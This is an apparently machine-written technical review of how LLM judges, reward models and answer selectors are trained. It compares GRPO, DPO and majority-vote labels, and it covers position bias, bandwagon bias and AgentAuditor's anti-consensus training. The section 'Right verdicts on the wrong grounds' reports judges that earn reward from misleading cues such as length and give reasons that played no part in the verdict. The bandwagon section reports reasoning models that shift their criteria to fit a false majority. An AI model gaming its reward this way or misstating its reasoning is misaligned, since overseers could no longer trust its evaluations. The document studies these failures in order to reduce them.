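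The recipes also differed in their prompts and how they presented the two answers. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the effect of each difference at the 8B size. With a plan-and-execute prompt like EvalPlanner's, the GRPO judge scored 58.9% on PPE Correctness. When trained on each pair in only one random order, it scored 58.3%. Both scores are more than five points above DPO's, so neither difference explains most of the gain. The comparison did not equalise training compute, which is a serious omission because GRPO has to generate text throughout training.

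Reinforcement learning did not eliminate the tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The 8B GRPO judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of PPE Correctness pairs when the answers switched places. Rewarding it only when it was right in both orders reduced this to 28.7%. Training a judge to score each answer separately from 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score, worked better. The share of pairs judged correctly regardless of order rose from 39.1% to 53.8%, with ties on 9.4%.

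Scalar reward models can still outperform trained judges. Whitehouse and colleagues list published scores for two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry reward model scored 67.5% on PPE overall. The judge, which had also learned from 1.27 million other examples, scored 62.2%, or 65.2% when it combined 32 judgments with the help of another reward model.

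However, a reward model may be more vulnerable to bad data. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF, a dataset of chat preferences, into four groups by quality and trained both the reward model and the judge on each. The reward model matched or beat the judge on the two better groups, but its accuracy fell below chance on the two worse ones, while the judge's stayed relatively stable. They measured quality by how much higher another reward model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one, so the worst groups probably contain many pairs with reversed labels.

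### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

If a judge model is rewarded only for its verdict, the reward doesn't depend on whether its reasoning is sound. The model can earn the reward by relying on a misleading cue, such as answer length, and giving a plausible reason that played no part in the verdict.

Chen and colleagues measured this with RightDiff, a judge that lists the differences between two answers, marks which ones matter and turns those into criteria. It then assesses both answers against each criterion and names a winner. They first trained the judge to imitate 50,000 such judgments from a larger model, then trained it with GRPO on 5,000 pairs. A separate model compared the judge's differences and criteria with a reference list. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one, multiplied by how closely the differences and criteria matched the list, so a wrong verdict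 received no reward however good its reasons were.

| Training of the 8B judge | RewardBench, % | RM-Bench, % | Right verdicts without matching evidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| GRPO, reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| GRPO, verdict × evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style is a less reliable guide to the better answer. It also nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts without matching evidence. That share fell to 5.1% with the full reward, which is less surprising because the full reward directly encourages agreement with a reference list. A language model wrote that list, so a judge that gave a valid but unlisted reason would be marked wrong on the evidence.

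A comparison of published models shows how much the ranking of scalar reward models and judges depends on the test. ArmoRM is a scalar reward model, while RM-R1, JudgeLRM and FARE are judges that write out their evaluation. Whitehouse and colleagues say that the original RM-R1 and JudgeLRM were trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | RewardBench, % | Its reasoning part | RM-Bench, % | Its mathematics part | Average of both benchmarks |
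|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 97.3 | 67.7 | 57.5 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B (Qwen2.5) | 85.2 | 86.7 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 77.7 |
| JudgeLRM, 8B | 82.2 | 93.7 | 74.4 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| FARE, 8B | 85.5 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| RightDiff, 8B | 86.1 | 86.2 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 81.1 |

ArmoRM has a higher average than RM-R1, JudgeLRM and FARE. It leads on RewardBench's reasoning questions but trails on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where JudgeLRM scores 29 points higher. The models had different starting points and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The mathematics result is still a reason for someone selecting mathematical solutions to test models on answers whose style doesn't indicate whether they are correct.

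### Accuracy at equal compute

A judge that is better at comparing two answers can still be a poor use of a fixed amount of computation, which could generate more candidates instead. In October 2025, Montgomery and colleagues compared their 1.5-billion-parameter reward model with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes out a check of each solution. On one H100 graphics processor, generating 32 solutions to an AIME problem took 1,434 seconds on average. The reward model scored all 32 in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check them all twice.

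The reward model's scores alone were worse than the vote on three of four test sets, so Montgomery and colleagues combined scores with votes. One method is the weighted vote described earlier, which compares total scores. Another, pessimistic verification, takes the mean score for each answer and subtracts a penalty for low support:

mean score − α ln(N) / (n + 1),

where N is the number of candidates, n is the answer's support count and α is 0.5. In the seating example, with invented scores, the methods give the following values.

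| Answer | Support count | Mean score | Total score | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.55 |

Best-of-N returns 60, because a single wrong solution happened to get the highest score. The plain vote returns 120, and both combined methods return 24. The two combined methods can also disagree. If the solutions ending in 120 had an average score of 0.40, their total of 2.00 would win the weighted vote, but pessimistic verification would still choose 24.

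With 32 real candidates, pessimistic verification beat the vote on all four test sets, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. These gains are modest, but they require almost no extra compute once the solutions exist.

Montgomery and colleagues then gave the reward model and Heimdall equal time for generating and checking solutions, using support counts with both. On AIME 2025, the reward model's best combined method led by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes but by only 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. In about 14 minutes, the reward model's system could generate and score sixteen solutions, while Heimdall's could generate and check only one or two. The lead shrank so fast because two more minutes let Heimdall's system handle four. Above roughly 22.5 minutes, extra candidates added less and Heimdall's more careful checking gave better results.

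The comparison puts judges at a disadvantage in two ways. Heimdall is about twenty times the size of the reward model, and it writes two checks for every solution. The NVIDIA selector reads all the candidates and writes one judgment of at most about 16,000 tokens, which was also the length limit for a single solution in the 2025 experiment. Writing that judgment should therefore take much less compute than writing two checks for each of eight solutions, although the selector also has to read a long prompt. Neither group compared this kind of judge with a reward model at equal compute.

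### Is a judgment easier to check than to write?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, offers a theoretical reason to fit a reward model before training a generator. RLHF, which takes this two-stage approach, often does better than DPO in practice, even though the two share an optimum in theory and a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the preference pairs it was fitted to.

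A reward model can rank new answers for further DPO training. In one experiment, researchers used DPO on human preferences to train Pythia 1.4B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The researchers then sampled 25 new summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same human preferences, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The win rate rose to 59.3%, compared with 52.2% after a second pass through the original pairs.

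One proposed explanation for why reinforcement learning with a reward model can outperform DPO is that recognising a good output takes a simpler function than producing one, a difference called the generation-verification gap. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so fitting the reward model first finds a simple rule for what is good. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among generators that are optimal under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all generators.

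Two tests support this account. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model selected summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter generator almost as well as a reward model of the generator's own size. In the second, the advantage nearly vanished when the gap in difficulty between writing and judging was removed. For two-word summaries, the additional stage raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. Another version scored summaries by word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so judging them required knowing the reference, which would also be enough to write it. There the additional stage brought no improvement (0.354 before and 0.352 after).

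These experiments did not test a selector, so applying the argument to one is an inference. For a judge that writes only "A" or "B", the argument gives no reason to train a reward model to score the verdicts. That reward model would have to work out which candidate is better, which is the judge's whole task. The case resembles the word-overlap test, with the correct label in place of the hidden summary.

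For a judge that writes reasons, composing a sound comparison can be much harder than checking its verdict against a label. With labelled data, that check is exact and needs no learned reward model. A reward model could still extend training to unlabelled questions by labelling one of two answers as better, but the judge would then also learn the reward model's mistakes.

An experiment by Razin and colleagues is strong evidence against applying the argument to DPO on candidate answers, even though the argument seems to fit that method best. DPO scores answers with a generator's likelihoods, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that reward models fitted held-out preferences better than such scores did. But in Razin and colleagues' experiment, which used Hamiltonian cycles, the DPO-trained model could recognise valid routes without being able to write any.

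### Choosing between the methods

The evidence favours reinforcement learning over DPO for training a judge when a developer has reliable labels and can generate judgments throughout training, most clearly for small models. DPO is easier to run because it can reuse judgments collected in advance, and at 70 billion parameters it lost little accuracy. A reward model is the better choice when there are many candidates and little time to check them, if the system combines its scores with support counts.

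| | Scalar reward model | Judge trained by DPO | Judge trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needs | Preference pairs or correctness labels | The same labels, plus right and wrong judgments for each question | The same labels, on questions that the judge gets right only some of the time |
| Training cost | Lowest: one network and no generated text | Moderate: judgments generated in one or a few batches, and a reference model | Highest: new groups of judgments throughout training |
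| Selection cost | One pass per answer | One written judgment per answer, pair or list | The same as for DPO |
| Known weaknesses | High scores for isolated wrong answers; sensitivity to misleading cues and reversed labels | Outdated judgments as the judge improves; falling probability of preferred texts; reasons that do not match verdicts | No learning from unanimous groups; sensitivity to algorithm and output format; right verdicts on wrong grounds |

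## What happens when a biased majority labels the pairs?

All the training methods compared so far depend on knowing which answer in a pair is better. Without an answer key, a developer can mark a model's most frequent answer as preferred. This works well when the model's mistakes are scattered over many answers, but when the model keeps making the same mistake, training on these labels reinforces it.

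### Preference pairs from votes

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used votes to train models that write answers. Their method, ScPO, runs in rounds. For school and competition mathematics, the first round works as follows:

1. Sample eight solutions to each problem from the current model, and count how many reach each final answer.
2. Drop the problem if the most frequent answer has fewer than half of the votes.
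3. Take a solution with the most frequent answer as the preferred text and one with the least frequent answer as the rejected text.
4. Give the pair a weight equal to the vote margin, which is the difference between the two support counts divided by eight.
5. Train by DPO plus a supervised term, both multiplied by this weight, with the current model as the reference model.

The trained model then generates the votes for the next round. In the seating example, 120 has five votes and 60 has one, so ScPO would prefer 120 to 60 with a weight of 0.5. The correct answer, 24, has two votes and appears in neither response in the pair.

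Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for two rounds and compared ScPO with the same kind of training on pairs chosen by a reward model or an answer key.

| Accuracy of a single answer, % | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Pairs chosen by a reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Pairs chosen by vote (ScPO) | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Pairs chosen by answer key | 64.3 | 20.3 |

Labelling the pairs by vote worked almost as well as using true labels. On a set of logic puzzles, ScPO raised accuracy from 11.6% to 18.1%, but almost all of the gain came from easy puzzles. Accuracy on the hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

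Without the weighting, accuracy after the first round was 2.5 percentage points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 points lower on MATH. Raising the threshold in the second step gives more reliable pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, a threshold of 10% of the votes left 6,700 pairs, in which the preferred answer was right 18 points more often than the rejected one. A threshold of 50% left 1,800 pairs with a gap of 57 points and gave the best model. At 70%, the gap grew to 68 points, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and most of the benefit of training disappeared.

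Zuo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains on the test questions themselves and gives a reward of 1 to each solution that matches the majority answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, adapted voting to translation and summarisation, where two good answers rarely match word for word. They sample 64 texts, keep the largest cluster of similar ones, and score each by its average similarity to the others. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring text to the lowest-scoring one.

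These methods train models that write answers, but votes can also label the training data for a selector. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge to match verdicts derived from its own current and earlier votes. *TRUER* (2026) describes two systems, CoVerRL and TTRL-CoCoV, that train a verifier on majority answers and then use it to choose new labels. It warns that the verifier can learn a wrong consensus and make the bias worse.

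### The Condorcet jury theorem

The theoretical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between a right and a wrong option, each voting independently with the same probability p of being right. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a right majority rises towards 1 if p is above 1/2 and falls towards 0 if p is below 1/2. With five voters, the majority is right 84% of the time when p = 0.7 and 16% of the time when p = 0.3.

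Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to DPO on vote labels and separate two sources of error. The first is sampling error, where a limited number of votes picks a different winner from an unlimited number. For m votes, the chance of this is at most exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²). When p is 0.7 or 0.3, the bound is 0.67 for five votes, which is loose, and 0.0003 for 101. The second is bias, where even unlimited votes would pick the wrong answer. More votes cannot reduce this error, and a developer without outside information generally cannot detect it, because a large majority for the wrong answer looks the same as one for the right answer.

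Separate runs of one model on one question satisfy the theorem's independence condition, since each run draws fresh random numbers. But p varies between questions and can be below 1/2 on some, even if the model is usually right. A vote among several models also breaks the independence condition. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* that such models often share training data, alignment biases and prompts, so several can repeat the same unsupported reasoning.

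### How many independent votes are there?

One can measure the effect of correlated errors by asking how many independent votes would give an equally reliable average. Let X be 1 for a right vote and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the N votes has variance v = p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has correlation ρ and therefore covariance ρv. There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so the variance of the mean vote is

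(1/N²) × [ Nv + N(N − 1)ρv ] = v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The mean of M independent votes has variance v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent votes, and a hundred count as 1.98. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of voters is worth more than two independent ones.

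### An example with 20% biased questions

Suppose every question has two possible answers. On 80% of the questions, each sampled answer is right with probability 0.7. On the other 20%, where the model has a misconception, each sampled answer is right with probability 0.3. A developer pairs the two answers to each question and labels the majority answer as preferred.

A single vote labels 62% of the pairs correctly. Five votes label 0.8 × 0.837 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 70% correctly. Unlimited votes reach 80%, because every label in the first group is right and every label in the second group is wrong.

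The votes on each question are independent, but across the whole set they are correlated, because a right vote makes it more likely that the question belongs to the easier group. The covariance of two votes is the variance of p across questions, which is 0.0256. Dividing by 0.62 × 0.38 gives a correlation of 0.11, so even unlimited votes are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. If nine independent voters were each right 62% of the time, their majority would be right on 77% of questions. This is close to the actual limit of 80%, but the formula matches variances, not majority accuracies, so the two differ. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the average of 62% would wrongly predict 100% for unlimited votes.

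A selector that fits the unlimited-vote labels perfectly also scores 80%. It never overrides the vote, so it does no better than counting votes.

Random label errors are much less harmful. If a flaw in the data pipeline flips each correct label independently with probability 0.3, only 70% of the labels are right, the same as with five votes. But the correct answer is still the more frequent label for every question, as it is at any flip rate below 50%.

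| Source of labels | Labels that are right | Accuracy of always choosing the more frequent label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key with 30% random flips | 70% | 100% |
| Majority of five votes | 70% | 80% |
| Majority of unlimited votes | 80% | 80% |

The last column assumes many separate labellings of each question. A selector normally learns from only one, so it has to average out the errors across similar questions. If this works, the selector can become more accurate than the five-vote labels, but it cannot exceed 80% by fitting them.

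Weighting by vote margin has the same limit. In the five-vote case, ScPO's weights would raise the correct labels' share of the total weight from 70% to 74%. Within the biased group, however, they would raise the wrong labels' share from 84% to 91%, because the largest margins there usually favour the wrong answer.

### What the loss does with a wrong label

The loss gives extra weight to pairs whose label contradicts the current scores, which is a problem when the model is more accurate than the voters were. Suppose a selector initially scores the right answer higher than the wrong one by 2 on every question. With the unlimited-vote labels, each correctly labelled pair has a weight of σ(−2) = 0.12 and each wrongly labelled pair σ(2) = 0.88. The wrong labels make up 20% of the data but account for 65% of the total weight.

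The result depends on whether the network can distinguish the two groups of questions. If it has to use the same margin for all of them, the opposing pulls balance at a margin of ln 4, or 1.39, and the selector still picks the right answer every time, though with less confidence. If it can recognise the biased questions or memorise individual pairs, it can reduce the loss further by reversing its choice on the second group, and so reproduces the vote. The same applies to a reward model.

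Wang and colleagues build on Dr.DPO, a robust version of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. It multiplies a pair's usual weight by the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference, raised to the power 1/b. With b = 1, two pairs with margins of +2 and −2 count equally. With b = 0.5, the +2 pair, which agrees with the model, counts seven times as much. Their method applies this reweighting separately to the pairs from each question, and more strongly where the votes are split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. But it is meant to correct only errors from limited sampling, and if the model shares the voters' misconception, reweighting by its current scores would preserve the mistake.

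Taking a majority can also make a split vote look unanimous, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote both produce one label. Under any logistic loss, unanimous labels push the model towards certainty. ScPO's weighting makes the training step for the 3–2 vote smaller but does not remove this push.

DPO has another effect when the labels are split. The table shows the probability that a selector assigns to the wrong answer on a biased question, calculated from the earlier one-token formula with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model.

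| Labels for the question | Share naming the wrong answer | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vote is a separate label | 70% | 0.70 | 0.9998 |
| Many labels, each the majority of five votes | 84% | 0.84 | above 0.999999 |
| Majority of unlimited votes | 100% | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |

The model trained with direct preference optimisation and the reward model both pick the wrong answer, but only the reward model's scores would show that the voters disagreed. This difference largely disappears if the developer discards the vote counts before training.

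### Repeated rounds

In ScPO and TTRL, the trained model produces the votes for the next update, so an early error can grow. The one-token formula gives a rough estimate of how fast, if each sampled answer is a separate label and the current model is the reference. Each round multiplies the log-odds of the majority answer by 1 + 1/β, which triples them at ScPO's value of β = 0.5. An answer with 55% of the votes rises to 65% after one round, 86% after two and 99.6% after three, whether it is right or wrong. This calculation treats every question separately and assumes each round reaches its optimum.

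The loop comes from relabelling with the trained model and does not require DPO. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same process in reinforcement learning, where rewarding a popular wrong answer makes it more frequent in the next sample and so more likely to become the label again. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability to 1, even if it is wrong. According to *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026), the leading answers compete when a model trains on a fixed set of answers, and one can predict before training which questions do not yet have a certain winner.

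In experiments, agreement rose without a matching rise in accuracy. In ScPO, the most frequent answer's share of the votes grew with every round on all three datasets. Between the first and second rounds, single answers became more accurate, but the accuracy of an eight-way vote fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH. A third round added less than one point to single-answer accuracy. Much of the training therefore seems to have brought single answers closer to what the vote already gave. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 problems with vote labels and with true labels. The majority's share grew much faster with vote labels, but accuracy did not improve to match. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse.

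A selector trained once on stored votes avoids this loop. The loop can arise if the selector's choices are used to train the model that writes the candidates, or if its verdicts are used to relabel the pairs for another round of training.

### How often the majority is wrong

How often the majority is wrong varies widely with the model and the task. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, the majority was wrong on between 7% and 43% of the questions in a test set. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

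*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, August 2026) tested majority voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna drew 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A majority vote over the 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. He had registered the prediction in advance and confirmed it on 151 questions he had not used to form it.

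Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The two findings are compatible because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and the vote is always wrong, voting lowers accuracy on that question by 20 points. Voting raises accuracy by 60 points on a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time and the vote always gets right.

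High agreement was a poor guide to correctness. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the majority was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama. If ScPO's threshold of half the votes were applied to Bahuguna's figures, it would keep 142 questions for Qwen and label about 38% of them correctly. For Llama it would keep 119 and label 32% correctly. These labels would be far less accurate than the ones that worked on school mathematics.

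Both models are small, neither is a reasoning model, and Llama's single answers were barely better than guessing. The question writers also designed the wrong options to be plausible. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current frontier model's majority answer is wrong.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but they can make a large share of those errors consistently. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several documents. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent took nearly the same steps each time and its majority answer was wrong. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. However, on the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were acceptable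 variants, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

Voting across model families does not remove the problem either. In a 2026 study cited by Bahuguna, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reworded versions of financial questions. Both models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors recurred in at least 80% of the versions. The two models shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance. If each model made such errors on 6% of questions, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.16. Under the formula for effective votes, models with that correlation would count as at most about six independent votes, however many were used.

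### Do wrong labels cancel out?

The 80/20 example describes a worst case, because the selector fits every label and nothing it learns from one question corrects what it learns from another. Real training updates the same network on many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that this can make wrong votes much less harmful than one would expect from their number.

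The study compared the GRPO training step computed from majority-vote labels with the step computed from true labels. In all five models tested, the two steps pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

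Their explanation is that errors on different questions point in unrelated directions, whereas the useful part of the gradient is shared. If a batch has B questions whose gradients or errors have an average alignment ρ, the squared length of their sum is proportional to B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ), the same expression as in the formula for effective votes. When ρ = 0, the length grows only as the square root of B. A shared signal grows in proportion to B, so unrelated errors become negligible beside it as B increases.

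Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels, and found that the structure of the errors mattered more than their frequency. Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random made the update smaller but did not change its direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the update lost that direction.

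This result suggests how a selector could become better than the votes that trained it. Suppose a model wrongly answers 120 to the seating question because of a mistake specific to that problem. Training on many other counting problems could teach the selector to reject 120 despite the label. But if the model ignores rotations in every circular arrangement, the selector learns the same wrong rule from all of those labels. Wilson and colleagues likewise expect vote labels to fail when a misconception is widely held, and when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate.

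There is some evidence of this transfer between questions. Among problems left out of training where the majority answer was wrong, the majority became right about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. But the model trained on true labels still finished with higher majority accuracy. These experiments used reinforcement learning on models that write answers. The argument should also apply to a single DPO or reward-model update, since both add up gradients from many questions, but it is weaker when a selector makes many passes over a fixed set of pairs.

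### Pairs that are right on average

Noisy pairs can also be useful because the preferred answer need not be correct every time. In ScPO's experiment with the lowest threshold, the preferred answer on MATH was right only 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one, and accuracy still rose by one point. Geng and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea, the delta learning hypothesis, in 2025. They take the preferred answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family, without checking individual pairs. According to the hypothesis, training succeeds when the quality gap between the answers is large enough and outweighs the noise, even if the larger model is no better than the one being trained.

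In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a fixed pair of models can introduce a different kind of noise. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share a of its answers and the smaller one in a share b, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

1/2 + |a − b| / 2.

If the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a judge that looks only for bold type identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not weaken this cue.

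In one study, OLMo2-1B was trained by DPO on one set of prompts, with answers from different sources. When a judge ranked answers from many models, average benchmark scores rose by 4.8 points. When the answers came from one large model and one small model, scores fell by an average of 0.1 points across several such pairings. Length alone could predict some of the labels, because Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer 82% of the time when paired with Qwen3-0.6B. For one pairing, a simple classifier could perfectly separate preferred from rejected answers to GSM8K problems using only their formatting. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average result for three of four trained models, but the average remained well below the result with a judge.

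Vote labels avoid this cue when one model writes both answers. But they could create a similar one if solutions that reach the popular answer tend to share a method or length. A selector could then learn to recognise the usual approach instead of the correct one.

Labels that are right on average also help a selector less than they help a model that writes answers. In the 80/20 example, the preferred answer is right 80% of the time and the rejected one 20%, a gap that could well improve a model's own answers. But a selector can beat the vote only on questions where the preferred answer is wrong. To choose correctly there, it has to apply what it learned from correctly labelled questions and go against the labels it saw for similar questions.

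## Can a selector with correct labels still learn to follow the majority?

Using an answer key removes the wrong labels that come from votes, but a selector can still learn to follow the majority. The majority is right on most training questions, so the answer labelled as preferred is usually the one with more support. A selector that can see the support counts can fit most of these labels by comparing the counts, without using the content of the answers.

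### Counting instead of reading

Suppose a developer trains a selector on disputed questions, where the candidates give two different answers and one of them is right. If the majority is right on 75% of these questions, a selector that always picks the majority answer scores 75%, both in training and on new questions of the same kind, but 0% on the questions where the majority is wrong.

Following the majority lowers the loss, but only up to a point. At the start of training, when both answers have equal scores, the average loss per pair is 0.69. A selector that uses only the counts does best by scoring the majority answer higher by ln 3, or 1.10. This gives the majority answer a 75% probability of being correct and lowers the average loss to 0.56. At that margin, the gradients from pairs where the majority is right cancel those from pairs where it is wrong, so any further reduction has to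 come from the content of the answers.

Further training can therefore teach the selector to read the answers instead of counting them, but whether it does depends on how hard the answers are to check. Comparing counts of 5 and 2 is much easier than finding a missing case in a proof. A small model, or one whose training stops early, may never learn more than counting, and a larger model may memorise the questions where the majority is wrong instead of learning to check answers. Overall accuracy on held-out questions doesn't reveal the problem, because a selector could score 75% by either method.

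Whether a selector can follow the majority also depends on how many candidates it is given at once. A listwise selector is given all of them, so it can count repeated answers even if the prompt gives no totals. A pairwise judge or a reward model that scores one answer at a time has no access to these totals unless the prompt includes them, although either could learn what popular answers tend to look like. Correct labels don't prevent such shortcuts, as the earlier experiment with wordy answers showed.

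### Judges that follow stated popularity

Language models can favour popular answers even before anyone trains them as selectors. Bandwagon bias is the tendency to prefer an option because other people are said to prefer it. To test for it, researchers add a sentence about popularity to a judge's prompt and see whether the verdict changes. In the template from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a sentence after the two answers says that a certain percentage of people believe one of them is better. The prompt also includes instructions to be objective and to ignore the answers' order, length and source, but no instruction to ignore their popularity. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses a version of this template with the percentage fixed at 90%.

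An early test, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), also checked whether the stated percentage mattered. When the sentence claimed that 0% of people preferred an answer, most models' choices changed greatly, but those of GPT-4 and Vicuna, an open model, did not. The study suggests that Vicuna reacted to the words "people believe" and not to the percentage. Most models still showed the bias when the stated share varied at random between 50% and 85%.

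Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably remove the bias. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted false claims that most people favoured the wrong answer, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reasoning model in the test, fell sharply. Reasoning models were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones on human preference datasets, but did better on factual questions. The written reasoning often contained an independent assessment, followed by a mention of its conflict with the stated consensus, and then a change of criteria to fit that consensus.

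*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes a case where GPT-4o-mini judged two answers to a medical question. The prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the shorter answer, and the judge chose it over a more detailed one that covered how the thymus changes with age. It switched to the detailed answer after receiving a critique from a second model trained to detect bias.

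These experiments show that judges respond to popularity, but not that training on correct labels makes them do so. The stated majorities were also arbitrary or false, so a judge could ignore them without losing accuracy, whereas a real support count is usually informative. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary preference training is unlikely to correct a model's existing bias towards the majority if support still predicts correctness in the preference pairs.

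### How AgentAuditor compares solutions

Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor to choose among solutions from several agents, which are language models that work on the same question and may discuss it. Instead of comparing whole solutions, it looks for the steps at which they part ways:

1. Split each agent's solution into short reasoning steps.
2. Merge the solutions into a tree. If a step is similar enough in meaning to one already at that point in the tree, the two share a node. Otherwise the new step starts a branch. Each node records which agents passed through it.
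3. Find the points of divergence, meaning nodes with two or more branches. For each, collect the shared steps that led there, the next few steps along each branch, and the branch's support.
4. Ask a judge, the auditor, which branch is best. Its instructions cover factual accuracy, logic, the constraints in the question, unstated assumptions and concision.
5. Follow the chosen branch to the next point of divergence, and continue until only one answer remains.

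Suppose three agents answer the seating question, and all start by counting 5! = 120 orders. Two stop there, while the third divides by five because rotations count as the same arrangement. The tree has one shared node and two branches. The auditor only has to decide whether the division is correct, and the two solutions that omit it appear as one branch instead of two separate arguments.

An early mistake could permanently discard the right branch, so AgentAuditor can keep several branches open and choose among their answers at the end. It sometimes falls back on the answer with the most support. Because the auditor reads short extracts, it used an average of 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read the full solutions.

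### Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization

The auditor can be a prompted model without further training, but Yang and colleagues also train it using Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization (ACPO). They take questions with known answers where some branches lead to the right answer and others to a wrong one, and find the earliest point where the correct and incorrect branches split. The prompt contains the shared steps, the branches and their support. The preferred text selects the branch that leads to the right answer, and the rejected text selects one that leads to a wrong answer.

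The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and only the choice of pairs is new. The data include questions with right and wrong majorities, and Yang and colleagues balance the branches so that neither position nor support reveals the label. If the correct branch had more support in exactly half of the pairs, a selector could not lower its loss below the initial 0.69 using the counts alone and would have to use the content of the branches.

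The auditor's prompt still shows the support counts, so training has to teach the model to ignore them. The current version of the paper reports no test of whether changing only the counts changes the verdict. It does report a test of branch order, in which shuffling the branches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on two sets of questions, although 11.9% of individual decisions changed on one set and 6.1% on the other.

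The first version of the paper described different training data, made up of majority-wrong questions. It also compared ACPO with standard DPO trained on pairs in which support was a better guide to the right answer. ACPO scored 1.1 to 2.4 points higher in all eight comparisons on GSM8K and AMC, a set of competition problems. This result is the closest thing to direct evidence that the choice of pairs affects how far an auditor follows the majority, but the current version leaves it out. The benefit of balancing also remains untested, because the comparison used majority-wrong pairs rather than balanced ones.

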